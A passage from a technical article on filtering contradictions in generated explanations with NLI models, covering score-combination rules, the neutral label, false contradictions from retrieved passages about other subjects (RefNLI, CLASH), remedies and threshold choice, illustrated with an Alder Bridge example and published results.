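### Four rules for combining the scores

Let Eᵢ and Cᵢ be the entailment and contradiction probabilities for piece i of the evidence, and Rᵢ its relevance. For the statement about lorries, four common rules give these results:

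- Top passage only, where t is the most relevant piece: C_t = 0.05
- Highest contradiction: maxᵢ Cᵢ = 0.90
- Highest entailment minus highest contradiction: maxᵢ Eᵢ − maxᵢ Cᵢ = 0.15 − 0.90 = −0.75
- Relevance-weighted sum: Σ RᵢCᵢ / (Σ RᵢEᵢ + Σ RᵢCᵢ) = 0.866 / (0.171 + 0.866) = 0.84

The 0.866 in the last line is 1.0 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.02, and the 0.171 comes from the entailment column in the same way. For all three statements, the rules give:

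| Statement | Top passage only | Highest contradiction | Entailment minus contradiction | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Alder Bridge opened in 1931. | 0.01 | 0.60 | +0.37 | 0.34 |
| Lorries still use the Alder Bridge. | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.75 | 0.84 |
| A local engineer designed the Alder Bridge. | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.60 |

A contradiction filter should flag only the statement about lorries. At a threshold of 0.5, using only the top passage misses that statement, using the highest contradiction score also flags the correct opening year, and using the weighted sum also flags the statement about the engineer. The difference works here if the filter flags only scores well below zero, such as those under −0.5. These numbers illustrate how each rule can fail but don't measure how often it does.

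Checking each statement against only the top-ranked passage takes one NLI run per statement. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting unsupported output, scores entailment this way. The verdict then depends entirely on whether the similarity search ranks the right passage first.

Using the highest contradiction score has the opposite weakness, because adding evidence can raise a maximum but never lower it. If each irrelevant piece had an independent 1% chance of a high contradiction score, a correct statement would get a false contradiction 5% of the time with five pieces, 27% with 31 and 63% with 100. Real pieces aren't independent, but there is some evidence of the effect. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare each claim with overlapping blocks of source sentences, and let one contradicting block outweigh any number of supporting ones.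 When they cut the blocks from 25 sentences to 15, keeping the overlap at five, precision fell from 0.768 to 0.679 while recall stayed at about 0.90. Smaller blocks mean more comparisons, but they also give the model less context, which could have caused part of the drop.

Subtracting the highest contradiction from the highest entailment lets strong support cancel a stray contradiction, as it does for the opening year. *R2VC*, a fact-checking system (Dixit and Pandey, 2026), uses the same idea in a penalty of 0.3 × max(0, maxᵢ Cᵢ − maxᵢ Eᵢ). The penalty therefore applies only when the strongest contradiction exceeds the strongest support. It is 0 for the opening year and 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 for the lorries.

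Taking the difference between entailment and contradiction scores can hide disagreement between sources. If an old passage supports a statement at 0.95 and a newer one contradicts it at 0.95, the difference is 0 and the filter doesn't flag the statement. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) instead label a claim contradicted whenever the highest contradiction score reaches its threshold, even if the highest entailment score also reaches its own. They argue that in science, affirming an unsupported claim is a worse error than rejecting a supported one.

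Their SciFact results cannot show whether that priority helps. A variant that skipped the NLI check and gave every claim the same noncommittal verdict scored 100%, which is possible only if every test claim carried that label. The difference seems the safer default when retrieved passages often describe different but related subjects. A developer who expects outdated passages could also have a person review statements that score high for both entailment and contradiction.

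All four rules treat each piece of evidence separately, so they can miss a contradiction that depends on combining two pieces. If the Alder Bridge is on Mill Lane according to one source sentence, and Mill Lane is closed to lorries according to another, neither sentence alone contradicts the statement about lorries. One remedy, which Schuster and colleagues used on contracts, is to join the strongest evidence on each side and run the NLI model again.

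Yu and colleagues have their language model recheck every claim against the full source. On one dataset, this raised recall from 0.655 to 0.718 with almost no loss of precision. On a larger one, recall rose from 0.881 to 0.920, but precision fell from 0.811 to 0.781. The fall in precision is a little surprising, because a second reading should in principle clear up false contradictions.

### Dropping the neutral probability

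The weighted sum flags the engineer because the neutral probability appears nowhere in its formula. The Birch sentence gives that statement 0.01 for entailment, 0.97 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction. After rescaling, the contradiction share is:

0.02 / (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.67

The NLI model assigned a 97% probability to the sentence having no bearing on the statement, but the rule turns this into a 67% contradiction score. Swapping the other two probabilities would lower the score to 33%. The verdict therefore depends on a difference of one percentage point, which is well within the noise of any NLI model.

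This kind of rescaling is common. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) checks an answer without a source text by sampling other answers from the same language model and using them as premises. Its contradiction score is exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)), where z_e and z_c are the NLI model's raw outputs for entailment and contradiction. The ordinary probabilities E and C are exp(z_e) and exp(z_c) divided by the same total over all three labels, which cancels, so the score equals C / (E + C). According to the paper, this ignores the neutral label and keeps the score between 0 and 1, but the ordinary contradiction probability is already in that range.

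The choice also makes published scores hard to compare. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, includes a version of SelfCheckGPT that keeps the ordinary three-way probability. On the Birch numbers, the original formula gives 0.67 and this version gives 0.02.

In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) give a reasonable argument for leaving the neutral label out of a sum. One decisive sentence usually comes with several irrelevant ones, whose neutral probabilities would outweigh it. Suppose one sentence contradicts a claim with probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95 (for entailment, neutral and contradiction), and four others each score 0.01, 0.97 and 0.02. The plain average gives 78% for neutral and only 21% for contradiction. Without neutral, contradiction's share is 94%, so the claim is correctly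 judged to be contradicted.

But the same formula can't distinguish this case from five irrelevant sentences, because it keeps only the ratio of contradiction to entailment, not their size. Taking the maximum avoids the dilution without discarding that information. A developer who prefers the weighted sum can flag a statement only if at least one piece of evidence has an unscaled contradiction probability of, say, 0.5 or more. In the bridge example, this removes the flag from the statement about the engineer, whose highest value is 0.04, and keeps it on the statement about the lorries.

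### The SciFact and CliniFact study

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tested the weighted sum on 2,035 claims, each with one source text. Of these, 448 came from SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with paper abstracts, and 1,587 came from CliniFact, which pairs claims from clinical research with publications. For each claim, they selected the five most relevant sentences, weighting embedding similarity at 90% and keyword match at 10%. A DeBERTa NLI model with general training, but none on these datasets, then scored each sentence separately.

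They chose among three combination rules using 166 other SciFact claims. For each rule they tried every threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 in steps of 0.01:

| Rule | Best threshold | Macro F1 on the 166 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant sentence only | 0.60 | 0.571 |
| Highest entailment against highest contradiction | 0.50 | 0.645 |
| Relevance-weighted sum | 0.52 | 0.724 |

The second rule picks the verdict with the higher maximum score, provided that score reaches the threshold. The weighted sum performed best, so the main test used it with a threshold of 0.52.

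However, the source supported or contradicted every one of the 166 claims, and the scoring counted any verdict of "not enough evidence" as an error. The tuning therefore favored rules that never gave that verdict. The researchers had removed 110 claims without annotated evidence from this set, which might have supplied examples of the missing category.

The threshold of 0.52 also leaves almost no room for an undecided verdict. The rescaled entailment and contradiction shares add up to 1, so both can be below 0.52 only if both are above 0.48. A claim gets "not enough evidence" only when its contradiction share falls inside that four-point band. In the main test, half of the claims belonged in this category:

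| Correct label | Claims | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 858 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Contradicted | 152 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Not enough evidence | 1,025 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

The system found 89% of the contradictions, but only 15% of the claims it labelled as contradictions actually were contradictions. Its overall accuracy was 37.4%, while answering "not enough evidence" every time would have scored 50.4%.

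The failures were concentrated in CliniFact, where accuracy was 27.0%, compared with 74.3% on SciFact. The system wrongly labelled 697 of the 1,587 CliniFact claims as contradictions, a false alarm rate of 44%. Of these 697 claims, 531 lacked enough evidence and 166 were supported by the source. A filter with this false alarm rate would delete a large part of a typical explanation.

The combination rule appears to have caused more than half of the system's errors on claims without enough evidence. The system mislabeled 978 of these 1,025 claims, calling 447 supported and 531 contradicted. In about 600 of these errors (61.5%), over 90% of the weighted probability was neutral. If the five sentences had equal weight, their contradiction probabilities in such a case would add up to less than 0.5, so no single sentence could reach 0.5 and the highest-contradiction rule would have left the claim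 alone. The real weights were unequal, so this estimate is only approximate.

In one of these cases, neutral had 97% of the weighted probability and the entailment share was 0.551, so the system labeled the claim supported. In another, the source did support the claim, but neutral had 96% and the entailment share was 0.517, just below the threshold.

The cause of the remaining 377 or so errors is less clear. Some may be the NLI model's own mistakes, and others may be milder cases of the same rescaling problem. Weak evidence is probably not the main cause, since three small language models given the same five sentences classified 79% to 84% of the CliniFact claims correctly. Running the other two rules on all 2,035 claims would have separated the causes better, but the study reports their results only for the tuning set.

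The researchers caution that differences between the labels may partly be differences between the datasets, because all 152 contradictions come from SciFact and all 1,025 claims without enough evidence come from CliniFact. The test therefore can't show whether the NLI model would find contradictions in clinical text, or how often it would raise false alarms on SciFact claims that lack evidence. The precision of 0.15 is a reason to be wary of one rule on one unusual mixture of claims, but it is a poor estimate of how well NLI filters perform in general.

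### HallDetect and the use of several chunk sizes

HallDetect, the system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026), uses the unscaled probabilities. A small language model copies up to ten claims out of an answer. HallDetect then divides the source document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks of roughly equal length. This gives at most 31 overlapping chunks, ranging from the whole document to a few sentences or just one. An NLI model compares every claim with every chunk. The claim's score is its highest entailment probability minus its highest contradiction probability, and the two may come from different chunks.

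Using a range of chunk sizes avoids having to guess how much context a claim needs. A claim that summarises a whole article may match only a large chunk, while a wrong name may be detectable only when the claim is compared with the sentence that contains the right one. Using more sizes also means making more comparisons, and taking the maximum score across them risks picking up a stray contradiction.

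To judge the whole answer, HallDetect takes the geometric mean of the n claim scores and subtracts it from 1:

H = 1 − (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

If any score is zero or negative, H is 1. The system flags the answer when H is at least 0.5, so one contradicted claim is enough to flag it, whatever the other scores are. A weakly supported claim can also be enough. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, which makes H 0.57.

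A claim scores near zero when every chunk is neutral on it. Oukelmoun and colleagues describe such claims as unsupported rather than contradicted, but the rule for the whole answer doesn't distinguish the two. In their worked example, which uses illustrative numbers, a summary adds that new stations will have underground parking, which the article never mentions. The highest entailment is 0.06 and the highest contradiction is 0.21, so the claim scores −0.15, which alone would flag the summary. Used this way, HallDetect checks whether claims are supported. A contradiction filter could use the same claim scores, but it would need a threshold well below zero.

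HallDetect was compared with the same NLI model applied to the whole document and the whole answer as one pair. The ranges cover three language models used to extract the claims.

| Dataset | Whole-document NLI: precision | Recall | HallDetect: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-CNN/DM (news summaries) | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.96–1.00 |
| TofuEval (dialogue summaries) | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.21–0.22 | 0.82–0.95 |
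| FalseSum (deliberately altered summaries) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.86–0.95 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical answers) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.31–0.51 | 0.89–0.98 |

On the news summaries, HallDetect missed at most 4% of the bad ones, while whole-document NLI missed almost half. But roughly four in ten of HallDetect's flags were wrong. On the dialogue summaries, nearly four in five were wrong, so a system that discarded everything HallDetect flagged would mostly discard good text.

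Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't separate the effect of splitting the answer from the effect of chunking the source, because the whole-document version does neither. That version also uses only the entailment probability and has no rule that lets one bad claim decide the result. Such a rule would by itself raise recall and lower precision, which is the pattern in the news results. The rule also matches how people labelled the news summaries. *GraphEval* (2024), which uses the same dataset, counts a summary as consistent only if every sentence is.

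Laban and colleagues did test the two splits separately in the SummaC experiments. With the NLI model trained on MNLI, splitting both texts improved results far more than splitting either one alone. HallDetect's gain may likewise depend on splitting both, although its NLI model had broader training and might handle long texts better.

### From statements to the whole explanation

A filter needs a verdict on the whole explanation if it can only show, withhold or regenerate that explanation, but not if it can delete or rewrite single statements.

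One approach is to average the NLI model's outputs. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) describes the common practice of scoring an answer by the share of its statements that the model labels as entailed. *HalluScan* uses 1 minus the mean entailment probability. *Can LLMs replace Neil deGrasse Tyson?* (2024), a test of language models on science questions, averages contradiction scores over sentences.

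Averages are useful for comparing systems, but they hide single errors. Measured against the Alder sentence alone, the three bridge statements have contradiction scores of 0.01, 0.90 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.32. If the explanation also contained nine correct statements at 0.01 each, the mean would fall to 0.09, even though the statement about lorries would still be wrong. Average entailment is also a poor fit for a contradiction filter because the statement about the engineer lowers it about as much as the one about lorries.

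The strict alternative is to score the whole explanation by its worst statement. *OpenHalDet* uses the highest contradiction score of any sentence. *ROSCOE* (2022), a set of measures for step-by-step reasoning, uses 1 minus the highest contradiction score between any step and any source sentence, on the grounds that one contradiction undermines the whole argument. That reasoning applies better to a proof than to a list of mostly independent facts.

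When the statements already have labels, the strict rule becomes an order of priority. Yu and colleagues label an answer contradicted if any claim is contradicted, "not in context" if no claim is contradicted but at least one lacks support, and entailed otherwise. *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (2022) applied the same order to the parts of a single hypothesis. A contradiction filter only needs to check whether any statement is contradicted, but it should keep the label of each statement because an explanation marked as contradicted may also contain unsupported additions.

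A rule that rejects an explanation if any statement fails will reject more correct explanations as they get longer. If the filter wrongly flags 5% of correct statements, independently of each other, it will reject 40% of flawless explanations with ten statements and 79% of those with 30. Laban and colleagues found that a strict rule lowered accuracy even on short summaries. They took the best entailment score for each summary sentence, then reached a balanced accuracy of 72.1% by averaging these scores and 68.8% by using the lowest. The lowest score did worse even though at least one of their datasets labelled a summary inconsistent if it had any accuracy error, which should have favoured that method. The reason is probably noise in the NLI results, which averaging smooths out but which can distort a verdict based on a single score.

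Some systems judge each sentence before judging the whole answer, which helps show a reader where the problem lies. *JointCQ* (2025) assigns each claim to the most similar sentence of the answer, marks a sentence as bad if any of its claims is bad, and marks the answer as bad if any sentence is. But it assigns a claim only if the cosine similarity is at least 0.5, so a bad claim that the splitter has heavily reworded may match no sentence and be left out of the verdict. Yu and colleagues avoid this by splitting one sentence at a time and recording which sentence each claim came from.

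None of these rules accounts for how much an error matters. *Adaptive Rigor* points out that a contradiction is more serious in a medical system than in a general chatbot, while an NLI model gives about the same score in both. Abdaljalil and colleagues have a language model mark some parts of a claim as critical, and only those can decide the verdict. In an explanation of the Alder Bridge, the language model could mark the ban on lorries as critical and the opening year as minor. The system would then withhold an explanation that got the ban wrong but only correct a wrong opening year, provided that the language model can reliably tell critical parts from minor ones.

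## False contradictions from passages about something else

In the scoring example, the NLI model gave a contradiction probability of 0.60 to two true claims, that the Alder Bridge opened in 1931 and that the Birch Bridge opened in 1958. The mistake becomes more likely if the statement reads only "The bridge opened in 1931". The people who wrote and labelled the standard training pairs assumed that both texts describe the same situation, and if there is only one bridge, the two years do conflict. But a retrieved passage may be about a different bridge from the one in the statement.

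### The same-situation assumption

Reference determinacy is the assumption that two sentences describe the same event or situation. Bowman and colleagues adopted it deliberately when they built SNLI, a dataset based on photo captions. In their example, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" is paired with the same sentence with "Atlantic" in place of "Pacific". The two contradict each other if they report the same sinking, but are neutral if they report different ones. They argued that without the assumption, annotators would find contradictions only between broad general claims. With it, even unrelated statements can count as contradictory, such as one reporting Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court and another saying that somebody had a sandwich for lunch. Captions reduce this problem because each pair describes one scene. For example, a worker who reads about a dog lying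 in the grass can assume it is probably the only dog in the picture.

The assumption still affects the labels. In one SNLI pair, the premise is "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis is that a man is driving down a lonely road. All five annotators chose contradiction, since a road with a crowd beside it isn't lonely. But the sentences contradict each other only if we assume the man and the race car are on the same road.

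*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which replaced captions with ten kinds of written and spoken English but kept the same procedure. Each worker read one line of text and wrote, among other things, a sentence that was "definitely incorrect about the situation or event in the line".

The neutral label does little to prevent these errors, because workers wrote neutral hypotheses as things that might be true of the same scene or event. A model trained on these pairs learns that neutral sentences add plausible detail, and few of the pairs combine texts on different subjects. Contradictions often replace one activity with another, as in the SNLI pair where a man inspects a uniform and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping". A passage about something else therefore probably resembles the contradictions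 in the training data more than the neutral sentences.

Annotators label very few contradictions when they don't assume that both texts refer to the same things. In *PropSegmEnt* (Chen, Buthpitiya and colleagues, 2022), raters compared single claims from one document with another document about the same entity or news event, and had to judge from context whether the two texts referred to the same things. Only 0.2% of their labels were contradictions, compared with about a third of the pairs in SNLI. This is partly because such documents mostly agree. The few contradictions were mainly about fixed facts, such as whether the 49ers, an American football team, joined the NFL in 1949 or 1950.

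### RefNLI

In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built RefNLI, a benchmark for testing NLI models on retrieved text. They took claims from VitaminC and from FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against Wikipedia, and retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each by keyword search. A RoBERTa model trained on several NLI datasets then classified every sentence in those passages against the claim.

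On FEVER claims, RoBERTa predicted contradiction much more often than entailment for sentences from the wrong Wikipedia pages, whether the claim was true or false. To find out how many such predictions were wrong, the researchers collected the sentences from wrong pages that RoBERTa had labelled as entailment or contradiction. They drew a random sample of 1,143 and labelled the pairs themselves:

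| Label | Pairs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 905 | The evidence can't support or contradict the claim on any reading |
| Ambiguous | 135 | The label depends on whether both texts refer to the same thing, which is unclear |
| Contradiction | 66 | Both texts probably refer to the same thing, and the claim is unlikely to be true |
| Entailment | 37 | Both texts probably refer to the same thing, and the evidence fully supports the claim |

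RoBERTa labelled two pairs as contradictions when one was ambiguous and the other neutral. The ambiguous pair has the claim "Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001" and a sentence about an unnamed "he" whose debut came in 2009. If "he" is Khan, the sentence contradicts the claim. The neutral pair has the claim that Wales has a large region rich in coal, and evidence about possible deposits of rare-earth elements in an unnamed place. Coal isn't a rare-earth element, so the evidence is irrelevant wherever the deposits are.

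The researchers then trained another model, T5-large, on different combinations of five datasets. Besides SNLI, MNLI, VitaminC and FEVER, they used ANLI, whose writers tried to fool existing models. For comparison, they also gave Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a general language model from 2023, eight examples in its prompt. All figures are percentages:

| Training data | Contradiction precision | Contradiction recall | Neutral pairs labelled neutral |
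|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 15.8 | 92.4 | 53.9 |
| All except SNLI | 17.4 | 90.9 | 63.8 |
| All except MNLI | 22.3 | 90.9 | 71.9 |
| All except ANLI | 19.9 | 89.4 | 70.6 |
| All except FEVER | 15.7 | 90.8 | 59.4 |
| All except VitaminC | 14.1 | 92.4 | 47.4 |
| SNLI only | 8.4 | 93.9 | 22.0 |
| MNLI only | 10.9 | 93.9 | 42.2 |
| ANLI only | 19.0 | 90.9 | 67.0 |
| FEVER only | 6.3 | 13.6 | 66.7 |
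| VitaminC only | 19.6 | 83.3 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (prompted) | 36.8 | 59.1 | 90.5 |

With all five datasets, T5 flagged 387 pairs as contradictions. These included 61 of the 66 real contradictions, and the other 326 were false. It labelled about 36% of the neutral pairs as contradictions. The published percentages correspond to 1,008 verdicts, so the scoring must have left out the 135 ambiguous pairs. A working filter has to keep or reject every statement, including ambiguous ones like the one about Sabbir Khan.

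RefNLI is better read as a stress test on pairs known to be difficult, so the 16% precision does not estimate precision in ordinary use. Every pair comes from a wrong page, and RoBERTa had already labeled it non-neutral, so the sample excludes irrelevant sentences that RoBERTa correctly labeled neutral. In ordinary use, the retriever often finds the right page too, which gives the filter more real contradictions to catch.

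It is also unclear which training data causes the false contradictions. Training on SNLI alone, which relies on the assumption most openly, gave a precision of only 8.4%. Training on ANLI alone gave a higher precision, and Chen and colleagues note that ANLI's annotation arguably enforced the assumption least. However, removing ANLI from the full mixture also raised precision, from 15.8% to 19.9%. The datasets differ in many other ways, and several of these gaps could be noise, since the 95% confidence intervals extend roughly four points either side.

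### Dropping training pairs with little word overlap

Chen and colleagues also tried to repair the training data. They reasoned that when a premise and hypothesis share few words, a label of entailment or contradiction probably depends on assuming that both describe the same situation. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that both texts contain divided by the number that appear in either. They dropped entailment and contradiction pairs scoring 0.15 or less, then resampled the neutral pairs to rebalance the labels.

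Contradiction precision rose from 15.8% to 20.3%, and recall fell from 92.4% to 84.9%. False contradictions fell from 326 pairs to 220, while the model found 56 real contradictions instead of 61. For most filters that would be a good trade, but leaving MNLI out of the training data did slightly better on both measures (22.3% precision and 90.9% recall).

The repair also leaves in the kind of training pair that leads to false contradictions between the bridges. The race car pair shares only the word "a" out of 17 distinct words, so its similarity is 0.06 and the rule drops it. The two sentences about sinking boats share six of eight distinct words, so their similarity is 0.75 and the rule keeps them. "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The Birch Bridge opened in 1958" have a similarity of 0.57. A model trained on the repaired data can therefore still learn that two similar sentences with different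 years or places contradict each other.

### Very high scores for unrelated text

Some models may produce false contradictions even for unrelated text. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) used bart-large-mnli, a ready-made NLI model trained on MNLI, to compare answers with retrieved documents. It reports that the model gave a contradiction probability of about 0.99 both to real contradictions and to unrelated text. The paper gives no table of results for this observation, so it is unclear how often this happens. If it is common, no threshold will separate the two cases for this model.

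Their system ignores the contradiction probability when it scores an answer, to avoid penalising the answer when the retriever finds an irrelevant document. It combines the entailment scores of the documents that show meaningful support, and returns 0.5 if none do. As a result, the score no longer separates contradictions from unsupported additions. The false statement about lorries and the unsupported one about the engineer could both get 0.5.

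A developer can check for the problem before choosing a model by pairing correct statements with passages from unrelated documents. Nearly every contradiction verdict on such pairs is false. (Many of the false contradictions on CliniFact had another cause, a scoring rule that dropped the neutral probability.)

### Minimum similarity

The simplest remedy is to ignore evidence whose similarity to the statement is below a minimum. Top-k selection always returns k pieces, even when none is relevant, but with a minimum it can return fewer or none. Giri and colleagues lower their trust score when the best retrieval similarity is under 0.30, but they did not measure this rule's effect separately.

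A minimum similarity score should help with clearly unrelated text, which matters if the NLI model behaves like bart-large-mnli. It is much less useful when the wrong passage is very similar to the statement, as the Birch sentence was in the scoring example. The RefNLI evidence also came from the top ten passages in a similarity search for each claim.

In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) searched for contradictions among 100 documents from a local government body, 29 of which they had included as distractors. Pairs involving distractors made up 58% of the candidates that similarity search returned, because unrelated policies use much the same administrative language.

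### Matching names and dates

A filter could also require the statement and the evidence to name the same subject. This would distinguish the Alder Bridge from the Birch Bridge, and would also handle an example from de Marneffe and colleagues in which one text gives the diameter of Pluto's moon and the other gives Titan's.

Matching passages to statements by name can discard real contradictions and keep false ones. "Since 1974, heavy goods vehicles have had to take the ring road" contradicts the statement about lorries without naming the bridge, so a strict name match would discard it. Ritter, Downey and colleagues (2008), in *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not*, collected apparent contradictions from 117 million web pages and found that most were consistent. One cause was different people with the same name, such as a John Smith born in 1883 and another born in 1997.

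One system estimates whether several people share a name from how much the extracted answers vary. Of 70 birthplaces extracted for Mozart, 66 were Salzburg, while those for John Adams were split between Braintree, Quincy and Worcester because several men have that name. A filter with five retrieved passages has too few mentions to make this estimate.

*Team Papelo* (Malon, 2019) describes the same problem with the name Ann Richards, which belongs to both a governor of Texas and an Australian actress. Its fact-checking system lets any supporting sentence override a contradicting one, so a sentence about the actress can't outweigh good evidence about the governor. This protects only statements that the source supports somewhere, so the actress's page could still produce a false contradiction for an unsupported addition about the governor.

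Matching dates is riskier, because a different date may be the error that the filter should catch. If an explanation gives 1932 as the opening year of the Alder Bridge, a rule requiring matching dates would discard the passage that gives 1931. Places have the same problem. De Marneffe and colleagues point out that two reports of attacks on Iraqi soldiers in different places are probably about separate events, whereas two texts that place President Kennedy's assassination in Texas and in Washington contradict each other, because he was assassinated only once. Including dates in their test of whether two sentences share a topic did not significantly change the results. No one seems to have published a measurement of a simple name match placed before a modern NLI model.

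### Adding the title or the surrounding text

Adding the document's title to the premise takes almost no effort and can make verdicts more accurate. Malon put the title of the Wikipedia page in brackets before each evidence sentence and trained ESIM, an older NLI model, with and without the titles. On FEVER claims, adding titles raised the share of correct verdicts from 51.7% to 63.9% and agreement with the correct labels beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) from 0.30 to 0.43. Titles soon became routine in this line of work. *A Multi-Level Attention Model for Evidence-Based Fact Checking* (2021) follows several earlier systems in adding them to help the model work out what each sentence refers to.

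Malon's result covers all verdicts, not false contradictions in particular, and his model was trained with titles. A ready-made model trained on SNLI and MNLI was not, so it may benefit less. The title also has to identify the subject, so "Bridges of the county" would not help the way "Birch Bridge" would.

Surrounding text can supply information that a title leaves out. Sami and colleagues gave language models pairs of policy clauses that an earlier step had marked as possible contradictions, first alone and then with the five clauses before and after each one. The researchers had written one clause of each real contradiction and inserted it into the documents.

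| Model | Documents | False contradictions: clauses alone | With context | Recall: clauses alone | With context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Local government | 29 | 5 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.1 | University | 29 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mistral Large | Local government | 48 | 19 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Mistral Large | University | 37 | 11 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Local government | 31 | 14 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
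| Llama-4-Maverick | University | 46 | 44 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Phi-4 | Local government | 214 | 9 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Phi-4 | University | 506 | 13 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

Adding context removed most of the false contradictions in nearly every case, often with a small loss of recall. Phi-4, the smallest model, labeled every candidate pair a contradiction when given only the clauses. With context, it was far more selective but missed about a third of the real contradictions.

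These results are for language models and may not carry over to NLI models. Sami and colleagues tested DeBERTa, an NLI model, only on isolated pairs, where its precision was 0.60 on the local government documents and 0.34 on the university ones. In the SummaC experiments, long premises sharply reduced the accuracy of a model trained only on MNLI. One or two neighbouring sentences are therefore safer than ten, at least until a developer has tested the model on longer text.

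### Resolving pronouns in the source

Replacing "he" with a name would fix the Sabbir Khan example. Malon decided against using software to resolve pronouns because it could be slow and add errors. He used titles as a faster substitute, so his results don't show how much full pronoun resolution would have helped.

RefNLI suggests that unclear references are the smaller part of the problem. Only 135 of its 1,143 pairs were ambiguous, and some of those involve a surname alone or a shared place name instead of a pronoun. In the 905 neutral pairs, the evidence was irrelevant under any reading, so resolving pronouns would not change the correct label, though it might help a model notice that the evidence is about a different subject.

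### A separate relevance test

The most direct remedy is to check whether the two texts describe the same thing before checking whether they conflict. De Marneffe and colleagues included such a test in their 2008 system, which first checks whether the main verb of the hypothesis has a counterpart in the text, then whether enough of the noun phrases match. They point out that a system that looks only for entailment doesn't need this step, since it rejects an unsupported statement whether or not the texts describe the same thing. By the same reasoning, a support check needs it less than a contradiction filter does.

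| Relevance test | Contradiction precision | Contradiction recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 32.9% |
| Main verb | 61.4% | 32.9% |
| Main verb and noun phrases | 61.9% | 31.7% |

The percentages correspond to 22 false contradictions without the test and 16 with both parts of it. Using both parts also lost one real contradiction out of 27. The result is encouraging, but the numbers are very small, and the system used hand-set rules instead of a modern NLI model.

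*A Straightforward Pipeline for Targeted Entailment and Contradiction Detection* (2025) scores the relevance of one sentence to another using a transformer's attention weights, which reflect how strongly the model links the two. An NLI verdict counts only if this score passes a threshold. That threshold is hard to choose, since the method accepted one example contradiction with a score of 0.1288 and another with 0.0008. These individual examples don't show how many false contradictions this filter would remove.

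A language model can also do the relevance test, but it probably needs to see more than the two sentences. In the university regulations that Sami and colleagues studied, a rule for faculty can't contradict a rule for staff. Such cross-group pairs made up 15.4% of the candidates from similarity search, and their share rose to 19.8% after GPT-5 mini screened the candidates for plausible contradictions. When the final model could read the surrounding clauses, almost none of its false contradictions were cross-group pairs.

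The relevance test adds little time if it runs only on statements that the NLI model has already flagged. GPT-5.1 checked 490 pairs in 73 seconds with ten requests running at once, and a single explanation would usually have only a few flags. But the test can reject real contradictions. On the local government documents, GPT-5.1 missed 24 of the 100 real contradictions, 16 of them because it rejected a pair that the earlier steps had found. In most of these rejections, it decided that the two clauses governed different situations.

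## Setting the contradiction threshold

The threshold is the contradiction score at which the filter flags a statement. Lowering it can only add flags. Any new flags on contradicted statements raise recall, and any on good statements raise the false alarm rate. Moving the threshold doesn't change how the NLI model ranks the statements. If a good statement scores 0.8 and a contradicted one scores 0.7, any threshold will misclassify at least one of them.

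### Why 0.5 is an arbitrary choice

A threshold of 0.5 would make sense if the score were the probability of a contradiction and both kinds of error were equally harmful. The first condition is called calibration, and it means that the source contradicts 80% of the statements that score 0.8.

NLI scores are rarely calibrated for this task, partly because contradictions are much more common in the training data. They make up about a third of SNLI, but perhaps one sentence in twenty of an explanation. Bayes' rule gives a correction in terms of odds, which are p / (1 − p) for a probability p:

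odds in use = odds from the score × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Here π₀ is the share of contradictions in the training data and π is the share in the data being filtered. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1, so with π₀ = 1/3 and π = 0.05, the corrected odds are 0.0526 / 0.5 = 0.105, a probability of 9.5%. The score would have to be about 0.90 for the corrected probability to reach one half. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the model was calibrated on its training data and that irrelevant passages look like the neutral pairs there.

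### How false alarms build up

A small false alarm rate per comparison becomes a large one per explanation. Suppose the NLI model wrongly scores 2% of comparisons above the threshold, the filter compares each sentence with five passages, and one high score is enough for a flag. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false flag is:

- for one good sentence: 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%
- for an explanation of ten good sentences: 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

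To bring the second figure down to 10%, the developer would need a false alarm rate of about 0.2% per comparison.

One misleading passage may cause false flags on several sentences, so fewer explanations are affected than the formula predicts, but those affected have more false flags. The starting figure of 2% is not especially pessimistic, since the rates are far higher on the difficult pairs in RefNLI.

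### Precision when contradictions are rare

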